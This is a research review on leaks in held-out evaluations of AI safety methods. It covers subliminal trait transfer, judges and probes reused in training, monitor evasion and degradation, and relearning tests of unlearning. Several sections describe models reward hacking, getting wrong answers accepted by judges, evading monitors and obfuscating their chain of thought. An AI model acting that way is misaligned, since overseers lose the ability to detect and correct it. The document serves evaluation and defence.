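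1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking numbers.
3. A filter removes any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. A student, which starts as a copy of the same model, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the prompt.

When asked for its favorite animal, the student may then answer "cat" much more often than before.

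If hacks can pass from model to model in the same way, a teacher inclined to commit C could pass on that tendency through honest programs, and a teacher trained to avoid C could pass on the avoidance. The developer might then see C decline and credit the labels on A, although the teacher had received labels on C. Most of the evidence concerns simple preferences, such as a favorite animal. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) lists the transfer of more complex behavior as an open question.

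### Can a developer prevent it by changing the training?

In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that the effect comes from LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that uses little compute. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small added matrices, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. With 10,000 number lists, the effect was strongest at medium ranks and disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters.

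They also found that the effect depends heavily on the prompt. One student, trained on lists from a teacher that favored wolves, named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty system prompt. A test that uses a different prompt from training could therefore miss the transfer.

In November 2026, Feng and colleagues showed that training all the parameters instead of using LoRA is not a reliable way to avoid the problem. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, and it was much too low for the smallest ranks. With the best learning rate for each rank, the smallest ranks showed the strongest effect.

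The amount of data also matters. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, but a student trained on the same lists with all its parameters did so only 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, training all the parameters also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect as adding more lists. At the higher ranks, 40 passes through 10,000 lists produced a weaker preference than two passes through 25,800.

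Feng and colleagues suggest that more data makes it harder for the student to memorize individual lists and easier for it to learn the tendency behind them. They also found that penalties that keep a student close to its original parameters made the transfer stronger, although such penalties might seem a sensible way to limit side effects.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also found the effect when they trained all the parameters of a small model, Pythia-160M. They then varied what the teacher and student shared. Their control students trained on number lists from a model without the preference. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded every control's, and how much it typically rose in those cases.

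| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

A preference can pass between different models, but usually much more weakly. In the experiment with *Terminal Wrench*, the teachers were Claude, Gemini and GPT models and the student was Qwen3-32B, so hidden transfer was probably weak. Readable traces of the hacking prompt are a more likely source of leakage there. Hidden transfer is a greater risk when a developer trains a model on answers from an earlier version of itself.

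### Better filters and on-policy data

A filter can fail even when it targets the right trait. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment on "phantom transfer", in which a teacher that favored, for example, the United Kingdom answered ordinary questions. The filter combined fixed rules with an LLM judge instructed to flag even subtle signs of this preference. Students trained on the filtered answers still acquired the preference, including students built on a different model from the teacher. Researchers later found faint traces of the preference that people and LLM judges could often identify by reading the answers. Some of what looks like hidden transfer may therefore come from clues that the filter missed.

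Another approach is to estimate how much each piece of training data contributes to the trait and remove the largest contributors. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested several ways of ranking individual tokens by influence. Most correctly identified the most influential tokens, but training on the lowest-ranked tokens sometimes transferred the trait as strongly as training on randomly selected tokens. The data left after filtering may therefore still transfer the trait.

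Having the student write all the training examples removed the source leak in the vampire experiment, but it does not help if the teacher still grades the text. Tang and colleagues had students continue passages of ordinary text, while the teacher supplied only its next-token probabilities. They screened the passages and continuations for the target animal and related words. The preference still transferred, and in fewer training steps than with number lists. A few hundred different texts, used repeatedly, gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts did.

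Much of the signal came from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names that never appeared in the text. When the calculation used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, removing 43 animal-name tokens sharply reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it.

In the running example, a teacher trained to avoid C could likewise assign low probability to the first few words of an input swap, even in responses where the student goes on to solve the problem honestly. A developer who searched the training text for C would find no examples and no flags. To rule out this leak, the developer would have to know whether anyone had trained the teacher against C.

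## Does a detector stay independent of the one used in training?

Even if no label for C reaches the training data, testing the finished model requires a way to identify which of its responses contain C. An experimenter who built the loophole can often do this with a program, as Wong and colleagues did for overwritten tests. No such program exists for most misbehavior, so a developer needs another imperfect detector to score the test. The score is reliable only if that detector's mistakes are largely independent of those made by the detector used in training.

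The detector used in testing can lose its independence from the one used in training in three ways. The developer may use the same detector for both, build or adjust a detector using examples of C, or use two separate detectors that make the same mistakes.

### One detector for both jobs

Suppose a model writes 100 responses that contain hacks, and the judge used in training flags 70 of them. Training eliminates the kinds of hack that the judge flags and leaves the other 30. The table shows the result according to four detectors. The three judges each flag 70 of the original 100 hacks, so they look equally good before training.

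| Detector that scores the test | Hacks flagged before training | Hacks flagged after training | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100 | 30 | 70% |
| The judge from training | 70 | 0 | 100% |
| Another judge that misses mostly the same hacks | 70 | 6 | 91% |
| Another judge whose misses are independent | 70 | 21 | 70% |

Reusing the judge from training makes the method look better than it is, because the hacks that survive training are the ones that judge misses. An independent judge undercounts hacks both before and after training but still gets the percentage fall right. If it also mistakenly flags the same number of honest responses before and after training, the percentage fall looks smaller and the method looks worse than it is.

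Reinforcement learning can add to the error, since it rewards whatever the judge accepts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems, rewarding it for answers it judged correct. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed, so rewarding the model's own verdicts caused the gap to widen. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, and it was only about 9 percentage points when the model could reason and started at 84% accuracy.

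Separate judges have the same weakness. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on the same kind of problem. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, acceptance of answers to held-out problems rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The error was smaller with a 7-billion-parameter judge, but acceptance still rose from 47% to 58% while accuracy ended where it had started.

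A developer who saw only the judge's figures would have called all of these runs successful. The same mistake in a held-out test would lead the developer to read a drop in the judge's recall as a drop in C. A similar problem arises when a single judge labels every type of lie in a dataset and researchers use its labels both to train a probe and to test it on a new type.

### A detector built or adjusted on the held-out class

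Examples of C can improve a test or spoil it, depending on where the developer uses them. A detector used only to score the test should recognize C. If it misses most of C, it will flag few responses both before and after training, and a useful method may look ineffective. But if a detector used in training has learned from examples of C, its flags act as labels for C. The method then looks better than it would for a developer who had never seen C.

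Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples of test overwriting from their own coding task. They took the examples from the original model and from three unmonitored runs that had ended in hacking. They then used the probe to penalize hacks in three reruns with the same random seeds and in seven runs with new seeds. The probe suppressed hacking in both groups, and none of the three reruns ended in hacking.

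The groups differed in representation drift, which measures whether training has changed a model's internal numbers in a way that affects the probe. To calculate it, one runs the same text through the original model and the trained model, then applies the probe to each set of activations:

representation drift = probe score on the trained model's activations − probe score on the original model's activations

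Because the text is the same, the difference comes from the activations. Probe scores run from 0 to 1, so a drift of −0.32 is a large drop.

| Probe used in training | Runs | Drift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the coding task | Same three seeds | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Trained on the coding task | Seven new seeds | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 |
| Trained on other examples of deception | Ordinary penalty runs | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 |

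The same-seed result is close to testing a classifier on its own training set. The seed mainly determines the order of the training problems, so each rerun used the same problems in the same order as a run that had supplied examples for the probe. The reruns were not exact copies, because the penalty changes what the model learns. To build such a probe, a developer would also have to let the same run hack first and then label the results, which is impossible for a hack nobody knows about. On new seeds, the drift was about as large as with a probe that had never been trained on the coding task.

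Hack rates alone would not have revealed this, because the probe also suppressed hacking on new seeds. The problem would appear if the developer later checked the finished model with the same probe, which would give the same text lower scores.

Other probes may still work after such training. Wong and colleagues trained deception probes at five depths in the model but used only the one at layer 22 for the penalty. Scores also drifted down at layer 18, but did not change at layer 9 and rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. When they screened out flagged responses instead of penalizing them, they found no drift, although models still learned to hack.

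**Setting a threshold** uses less information than training a detector, but it can still leak labels. Wong and colleagues set their judge's threshold using labeled responses to the coding task, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. They acknowledge using data from the task and say they found it hard to calibrate the judge accurately without it. For the probes in their other two tasks, they suggest measuring the false positive rate in the first 15–20 steps of training instead, which requires no examples of the hack.

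Changing a detector's threshold cannot improve its AUROC, but it can determine whether a class receives any flags. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained language models to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". A judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and answers above a threshold earned a reward. One judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, so it rejected that answer at the strictest threshold, 0.98.

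Yue and Vance then asked the trained models for capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that had not come up in training. When a judge built on Gemma, Google's open model, accepted as many answers as an answer key would, a Llama model refused to name 3% of the capitals it had known before training. At the judge's strictest setting, the model refused to name 91%. Yue and Vance did not use labels for former states to choose these settings, but a developer who tuned a threshold on C could change the supervision just as much.

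### Different judges, same mistakes

Testing with a judge from another company works only if the two judges make different mistakes. Judges often make the same mistakes, even before anyone trains a model against them.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges choose the better of two responses and measured the correlation between the judges' errors. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as this number of independent judges:

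effective judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a lower figure, 2.18, for a panel of nine.

More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.56 between leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, although each was right at least 91% of the time. Together, the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. The average correlation was about the same between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). However, the earlier *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated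 errors even between language models and a different type of judge.

In Hossain and colleagues' study, the most independent pairs of judges combined a leading model with a small open one and had a correlation of 0.07. A weaker judge can therefore add information that a second strong judge would not, even though it makes more errors.

Shared mistakes can also be concentrated in one class of answers. Yue and Vance used judges from different developers, but when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. The judges often rejected correct capitals of former states, so a majority vote of five judges didn't help. After training against that vote, the two models in the study refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known.

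Twelve verdicts caused most of this loss. The 750 training questions included only 12 capitals of former states that the Llama model answered correctly. Yue and Vance copied one judge's verdicts and changed only those on these 12 answers, by hand. The model refused to name 31% of the former capitals in the test when none of the 12 answers were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all were. With a more lenient set of verdicts, the rate rose from 5% when all 12 were accepted to 90% when all were rejected.

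This is close to the experiment missing from studies of gradient routing, because it varies the flags on only one class. It shows that mistaken flags on a few examples can spread to a whole class. However, training used each question about five times and sampled eight answers each time, so four rejected answers could produce about 160 flags. The class was also easy to recognize, because the question names a former state. By contrast, a monitor can flag C only after a model produces it.

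If a second judge shared these mistakes, it would count many of the lost answers as errors avoided. When both judges make the same mistaken flags, the method therefore looks better than it is, as it does when both miss the same misbehavior.

### What training does to judges that took no part in it

Correlations measured before training do not show whether a judge not used in training will still work afterward. Wong and colleagues checked this on three runs in which they had penalized the model using a judge built on Qwen3 235B. That judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three judges not used in the training also fell, by 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1.

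About 70–80% of the loss therefore carried over to judges from other developers. The estimates are rough, with a 95% interval of 12–48% for GLM 5.1. All four judges used the same prompt, and Wong and colleagues note that stronger judges or better prompts might have degraded less.

Zhou found that the transfer varied between judges. After training, the original model accepted 91% of the wrong answers, up from 65%. The rate rose from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge but only from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge. Even when all three had to agree, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

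Changing the judge's procedure worked much better than using a judge from a different developer. Zhou's judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when prompted to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before assessing the model's. This method requires a judge that can solve the task, and it is less useful for misbehavior that has no single correct answer to compare against.

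Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that the connection between two judges can decide whether the test judge works. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, to score the test and to produce training data for smaller judges. They then trained other models against the smaller judges:

- When the smaller judges had learned only to predict the large judge's scores, most models eventually earned the maximum score from the judge used in training. The large judge's scores fell, so it still detected the problem.
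- When the smaller judges had also learned to imitate the large judge's written reasoning, scores from both rose. Liu and colleagues read the responses of one of these models and found that it did not deserve its high scores.

The smaller judges may have picked up some of the large judge's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning, so that a model trained against a smaller judge also misled the large one. That cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1, which supplied none of the training data, also gave undeservedly high scores to the model Liu and colleagues examined.

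An apparent gain can also persist when the judge changes. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) improved an agent's instructions using scores from one family of models, then had a model from another family score the results. The gain was 0.069 with the original judges and 0.129 with the new one. With only 12 tasks, this is weak evidence that the gain was larger than the original scores showed, but those scores do not seem to have overstated it.

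### Feedback spillover between monitors and probes

The term "feedback spillover" first described an effect within a single response. OpenAI had proposed training only against monitors that read a model's final output, so that its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) would stay useful for monitoring. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this training can still change the reasoning, because a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may also begin to write safe-looking reasoning. A post about the work, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, reports that two countermeasures made the reasoning easier to monitor in two of three settings, without hurting performance.

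Feedback spillover occurs when training against one monitor changes how well another, unused monitor works. In 2026, researchers tested for it between language-model monitors and probes, which might seem different enough to be independent.

They trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP-Honeypot, a set of programming tasks in which code earns reward by passing a public test, so the model can hard-code the answer (hack B in the running example). In most runs, the reward also fell as a monitor's suspicion score rose. They used two language models as monitors, a weak one (Claude Haiku 3, with an AUROC of 0.90 on example hacks) and a strong one (DeepSeek-chat, with 0.99). Each monitor had one version that read only the output and another that also read the chain of thought.

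They also used two probes, one of which was trained on hacks and honest solutions to these same problems. They computed the probe scores by running the trained model's text through a frozen copy of the original model. This ruled out representation drift, so any change in the probes' performance had to come from what the trained model wrote.

The researchers measured each monitor's ability to separate hacks from honest responses with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

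d′ = (average score on hacks − average score on honest responses) / standard deviation of the scores

If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 0 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5 and a d′ of 3.75 to an AUROC of 0.996.

This measure separates **evasion**, where hacks receive lower suspicion scores than before, from **degradation**, where d′ falls, meaning the monitor has become worse at telling hacks from honest work. Suppose hacks initially average 0.9 and honest responses 0.5, and both averages then fall by 0.3. The gap is unchanged, so the model has evaded the monitor without degrading it. The old threshold of 0.7 would now miss most hacks, but a threshold of 0.4 would work as well as 0.7 did before.

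The table shows the main effects on d′, after subtracting the change in runs without a monitor. It covers only runs in which the model hacked more than 10% of the time at some point.

| Monitor used in training | Effect on other monitors |
|---|---|
| Strong language model | Most became better at separating hacks from honest responses |
| Weak language model | Both probes seemed to become worse |
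| Probe | All the language-model monitors became considerably worse |

Training against a probe may even have worsened the language-model monitors more than the other probe, though the error bars are wide. Most monitors also became slightly worse in unmonitored runs, probably because the model's responses changed as it hacked more, which is why the comparison with those runs matters.

The result for the strong monitor is the main evidence that training doesn't always spoil a held-out monitor. An important limit is that the model rarely learned to evade the strong monitor. When hacks did become slightly less suspicious to the strong monitor, the weak monitor's scores fell by at least as much. Many of these changes were as small as a drop from 1.0 to 0.9, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if a model evaded a strong monitor completely.

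A held-out monitor can degrade without missing more hacks. In one run, the researchers trained the model against the weak monitor that read both the chain of thought and the output. The AUROC of the strong monitor with the same access fell from 0.996 to 0.810, and its d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25. The strong monitor still gave hacks high scores, but it also scored honest responses higher than before. A developer who relied on it would have overestimated the remaining misbehavior. The weak monitors and both probes lost all ability to separate hacks from honest responses.

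Evasion seemed to spread between monitors more than degradation did. If that holds in general, a developer could often restore an unused monitor by choosing a new threshold after training. The developer would need some responses from the trained model that are known to be honest, and examples of C to check how many the new threshold catches. Those examples don't leak labels into training if they are used only to score the test.

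The researchers caution against relying on any single correlation in their results. They trained one starting model a few dozen times in one environment, and many comparisons rest on few runs. They say they could not have predicted whether training against one kind of detector, language models or probes, would help or harm the other. They tentatively think that developers who train against one kind and test with the other will often be fine, but should measure the risk.

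Monitors that degraded usually did so gradually, so checking them several times during training could reveal the problem before the final test. But if the developer also uses those checks to decide which runs to keep, the held-out monitor is no longer independent.

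## Do unlearning tests keep their held-out facts independent?

Unlearning is further training meant to remove something a model has learned, such as facts useful for building weapons or private details about a person. The developer puts the knowledge to remove in a forget set and the knowledge to keep in a retain set. After unlearning, the model may do no better than chance on questions about the forget set, but it may still store the facts and have learned only not to give them as answers.

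Researchers use a relearning test to check whether a model still stores facts it was meant to forget. They unlearn the whole forget set, fine-tune the model on some of the forgotten facts, and ask about the others. Suppose a model has unlearned the birth years of two strangers, Ana and Ben. Ana's birth year gives no clue to Ben's, so if fine-tuning on Ana's brings back Ben's, the model must have stored Ben's all along.

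In a relearning test, the facts used for fine-tuning are the seen class, and the remaining facts are the held-out class. A leak is anything in the fine-tuning data that helps the model answer held-out questions. Recovery of the held-out facts counts against the unlearning method, so a leak usually makes the method look worse than it is. In a test of reward hacking, a leak makes a method look better, because success means C declines.

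### Choosing facts that cannot be guessed

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, require facts that someone could not realistically guess even if they knew all the others and the rest of the training data. For example, someone could guess from general knowledge that the World Health Organization was founded in the twentieth century, but could not tell whether the year was 1948 or 1949.

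They define removal in similar terms. If *Y* is the answer to a question and *U*(*θ*) is the model's parameters after unlearning, the method has removed the answer when:

*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. A value of zero means the parameters would be the same, apart from chance, if the organization had begun in 1949. Deeb and Roger estimate *I* from the model's accuracy on held-out facts after fine-tuning.

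They used four sets of multiple-choice questions, each divided into five parts of 157. They fine-tuned on four parts and tested on the fifth.

- Years: the dates of major events in the twentieth century.
- MMLU: a general exam, divided so that the held-out part covers different subjects from the other parts.
- WMDP-Deduped: questions about biological and cyber weapons.
- Random Birthdays: invented names with random birth years, which they first had to teach the model.

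The weapons questions needed the most work, because several questions in the original WMDP test rely on the same fact. Two, for instance, are about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Deeb and Roger removed questions that test a skill and used software to find pairs with similar meanings. Only 785 of 3,260 questions remained. Most of the discarded questions were not real duplicates, but Deeb and Roger accepted losing them to keep the facts independent.

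They tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. Gradient difference trains the model away from the forget set and toward the retain set. RMU disrupts the model's activations on dangerous text. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. They compared each unlearned model with the original:

recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / held-out accuracy of the original model after fine-tuning

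For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. In 2024, this was strong evidence that the methods mostly hid knowledge.

A leak is unlikely to explain a recovery rate as high as 88%. If the original model scores 80%, that rate means an accuracy of about 70%. A model that knows nothing would score 25% on four-option questions, so even perfect removal gives a recovery rate of 31%. If the model had no stored knowledge of the other facts, fine-tuning on 628 facts would have to raise its accuracy on them from 25% to 70%.

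Deeb and Roger measured this effect for the birthdays by fine-tuning a model that had never learned them. Its best held-out accuracy was 31.2%, so the training questions taught it little about the held-out ones. RMU still had a high recovery rate on the birthdays, which is clean evidence that it hid the facts. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers had recovery rates below 35%, close to the rate for a model without the facts if the original model knew nearly all of them.

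They also confirmed that the test can detect facts that are known to remain in the model. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 98% to 35%, and the relearning test brought it back to 83%.

These tests can be sensitive to small flaws in the data. An early version of Random Birthdays accidentally contained a few repeated names with different birth years, and the relearning test recovered the birthdays after every unlearning method. When Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates after a reviewer asked about them, most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and training on wrong answers. They do not explain why, and a few repeated names with conflicting dates could not have directly supplied most of the answers.

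### A weaker condition: no direct answers

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, required only that the fine-tuning data contain no direct answer to a test question. The data could still be closely related to the answers. Their attack depends on this relationship, because they expected fine-tuning on some information to bring back related information that the model had unlearned.

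One of their tests used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. For each of ten authors, they held out every question that mentioned a particular book and fine-tuned the unlearned model on some of the rest. After being fine-tuned only on questions that mentioned "Promise by the Seine", the model again named "Le Petit Sultan", another book by the same author. In a second test, they fine-tuned a model on Harry Potter text without any sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", and it again produced her name. In both tests, the model produced the held-out title or name more than 70% of the time after light unlearning and less often after longer unlearning.

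Whether the weaker condition is good enough depends on the format of the test's questions. Passages about Harry and his other friends reveal a lot about Hermione, but a model that had never seen the books could not produce her name from passages that omit it. If the question were multiple choice with four names, the model might be able to use the same passages to rule out three of them.

Even the weaker condition excludes some earlier tests. Hu and colleagues point to one in which researchers fine-tuned a model on the first three Harry Potter books and then asked it who Harry's friends were.

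### Learning about one author from questions about another

In 2025, Feng, Xu and colleagues showed in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that a multiple-choice test can leak even when the model has nothing to recover. They wrote TOFU-MCQ, which has ten questions for each of TOFU's 200 authors. They fine-tuned the small model Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it could not have learned about those authors earlier, but its accuracy on the held-out questions still rose significantly.

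The same rise could occur in a model that retained nothing from TOFU after unlearning, but a researcher who saw it would probably conclude that the facts were still hidden in the model.

Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations but do not isolate them. Fine-tuning may teach a model the answer format, such as replying with the letter of an option. It may also teach the model patterns in how the questions were written. If the correct option tends to be the longest or the most flattering, a model can learn that from questions about any author.

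The original TOFU contains patterns of this kind. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) lists several of TOFU's yes-or-no questions, such as whether an invented author has received international recognition, and the answer to each is yes. A model that learns from some authors that the answer is usually yes can answer correctly about an author it has never encountered.

The same author may also appear in both training and test. Feng and colleagues describe the questions as covering distinct people, but each author has ten questions, and the paper does not explain how they divided them. If they chose the training questions at random, many held-out questions would concern an author from the training set:

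| Training questions | Held-out questions about an author in the training set |
|---|---|
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 61% |
| 500 | 93% |

One fact about an author can help a model guess another. For example, a birthplace may suggest where a novel is set. Putting all the facts about each author in either the training set or the held-out set would prevent this, but the two sets would still share an answer format and writing patterns.

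**Prompts can leak answers too.** Some researchers test unlearning by searching for a string of text that brings back the knowledge when they put it before each question. Feng and colleagues calculate how much information such a string can hold. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits:

100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500

Specifying the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits (1,300 × 2 × 0.55), so in principle the string could contain every answer the model got right.

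To test the idea, they trained a small Llama model on the biology questions in WMDP until it had memorized them, then used that model and seven of the questions to find a string. Putting the string before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may simply have helped the model use what it already knew, so the gain does not show that the string contained the answers. A string built from seven questions seems unlikely to encode the answers to hundreds of others.

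**The scoring method can change the conclusion.** A researcher can take the model's answer to be either the letter or the full option text that it considers most likely. Feng and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, unlearned models regained the original model's accuracy on the biology questions when scored on letters but not when scored on full text, especially after an unlearning method called NPO. Fine-tuning may have mainly improved the models' ability to pick letters, or the full-text score may miss knowledge that is still there. In the second case, the relearning test would make the unlearning method look better than it is.

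Some of the earlier evidence still holds despite these problems. Feng and colleagues cite a test by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, and fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set then restored it to 62.4%. Five examples could teach a model the answer format, but not the answers to hundreds of biology questions.

### Subtracting what the fine-tuning teaches

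The control is to repeat the same fine-tuning on a model that never learned the facts. Whatever it gains on the held-out questions comes from the fine-tuning, so the researcher can subtract it:

recovered knowledge ≈ held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning − held-out accuracy of the never-taught model after the same fine-tuning

The table shows a hypothetical example with four options per question.

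| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Apparent recovery | Recovery beyond the never-taught model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught | 25% | 40% | 15 points | 0 |
| Unlearned with method P | 26% | 70% | 44 points | 30 points |
| Unlearned with method Q | 26% | 42% | 16 points | 2 points |

Without the control, both methods seem to have failed. With it, only P clearly hid the facts.

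The never-taught model should otherwise match the unlearned one. For invented facts, a researcher can create one by training the same starting model without the forget set. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) runs its relearning attacks on such a model and finds that some attacks are uninformative. With one training algorithm, no model's score changed, including the never-taught model's. With another, every model lost its general abilities. The strongest attack trained on the forgotten examples, so a never-taught model would have learned from it too.

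For facts from pretraining, there is rarely a matching model that wasn't trained on them, so the choice of facts matters more. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on 1,020 of WMDP's biology questions and tested them on another 255. None of the well-known methods it tried prevented relearning once the learning rate was high enough. But Deeb and Roger kept only 785 questions for biology and cybersecurity combined, so these 1,275 probably include related questions that they would have removed, and some of the recovery may be carry-over from related questions used in fine-tuning.

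*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) follows Deeb and Roger's procedure but makes 100 passes through the weapons questions instead of six, then reports the highest smoothed accuracy reached during those passes. The longer attack is more likely to expose hidden facts. It also gives the model more time to learn patterns shared by the questions, so a control would have to run just as long.

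### Tests with little room for a leak

Singh and colleagues reduce the problem by asking open-ended questions. Their test set has 100 questions about five historical events, including the Salem witch trials and the Challenger disaster. The answers are specific names, dates and places, which are hard to guess.

They ask each question in about 30 ways and count a fact as forgotten only if every answer is wrong. By this standard, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model knew 76% of the facts at the start.

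Their unlearning method, JensUn, trains the model to reply "No idea" to questions in the forget set and to respond as before to those in the retain set. They compared it with other methods after fine-tuning on either 200 general facts from subjects such as geography and sports, or facts about related events, such as Apollo 11 for the Challenger disaster.

| Method | Known after unlearning | After fine-tuning on general facts | After fine-tuning on related facts |
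|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, twice as many unlearning steps | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Even without a control, the rise from 2% to 51% is convincing evidence that the model had already stored most of what it recovered. It could not have learned who was the first person executed at Salem from general facts about sports and geography.

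JensUn's rise to 23% suggests that its perfect score after unlearning came partly from hiding facts rather than removing them. Doubling the unlearning steps almost eliminated this recovery, but the extra steps could have either removed the facts or hidden them more deeply.

Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned a JensUn model on forgotten facts about two of the five events and tested it on the 60 questions about the other three. The model answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. If the original model did as well on these questions as on the full set, it would have answered about 46 correctly.

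A leak cannot explain a low score like this, because a leak would only have raised the number of correct answers. But the score does not prove that the facts were removed. Deeb and Roger note that if a method hides each fact in a different part of the model, fine-tuning on some facts may not reveal the others.

In a narrower test, Singh and colleagues made a model unlearn the 20 Salem questions and then fine-tuned it on 2, 5 or 10 of them. The model correctly answered 0 of the 18 held-out questions in the first case, 1 of 15 in the second, and 1 of 10 in the third. These samples are small, and one correct answer in ten is compatible with a true recovery rate above 40%.

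Splitting the questions within an event also leaves room for a kind of leak that holding out whole events avoids. For example, one question is which battle ended the Tang dynasty's expansion into Central Asia, and the answer is the Battle of Talas, one of the five events. The prompt for generating the questions required each one to make clear which event it was about, so other questions about the battle would probably give away the answer.

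### When unlearning damages the model

Unlearning can damage a model so badly that it fails on almost everything. Fine-tuning may then restore the model's general ability to answer questions, which also raises its score on the forget set. This differs from a leak because the facts may have been in the model all along. The unlearning method had damaged the model as a whole instead of targeting those facts.

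This may have happened in one of Hu and colleagues' tests, in which a language model graded written answers to weapons questions. In their example, the unlearned model produced broken fragments of text, while the relearned model wrote full sentences on the topic. Part of the relearned model's higher grade may come from its writing readable English again.

The never-taught control would miss this, because a model that never learned the facts is not damaged. A researcher also has to measure accuracy on unrelated questions before and after the attack. If that accuracy rises along with accuracy on the forget set, the recovery on the forget set is weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

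An unlearning method can also look robust because it has damaged the model. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, unlearned weapons knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B with 12 methods, then ran a relearning attack that made five passes through 50 documents from the forget set. After three methods that left the model badly broken (gradient ascent, gradient difference and LoKU+FILA), the attack recovered at most 1.2 percentage points of accuracy on the weapons questions. It recovered 27 points after RMU and 30 after a variant of RMU, both of which had left the model's performance on general text almost unaffected. The broken models would seem the most secure to a researcher who looked only at recovery.

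### Removing a subject during pretraining

Shilov and colleagues' method, SGTM (Selective GradienT Masking), applies gradient routing during pretraining and reserves a small set of parameters for the unwanted subject. Text labeled as safe trains the model with the reserved parameters switched off, and unlabeled text updates all the parameters. The researchers compared SGTM with models that had never learned much about the subject and checked whether it damaged the model.

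They used SGTM to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also left out the articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on all the articles.

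| Model | Steps to regain biology | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Trained without biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Trained without biology or related articles | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

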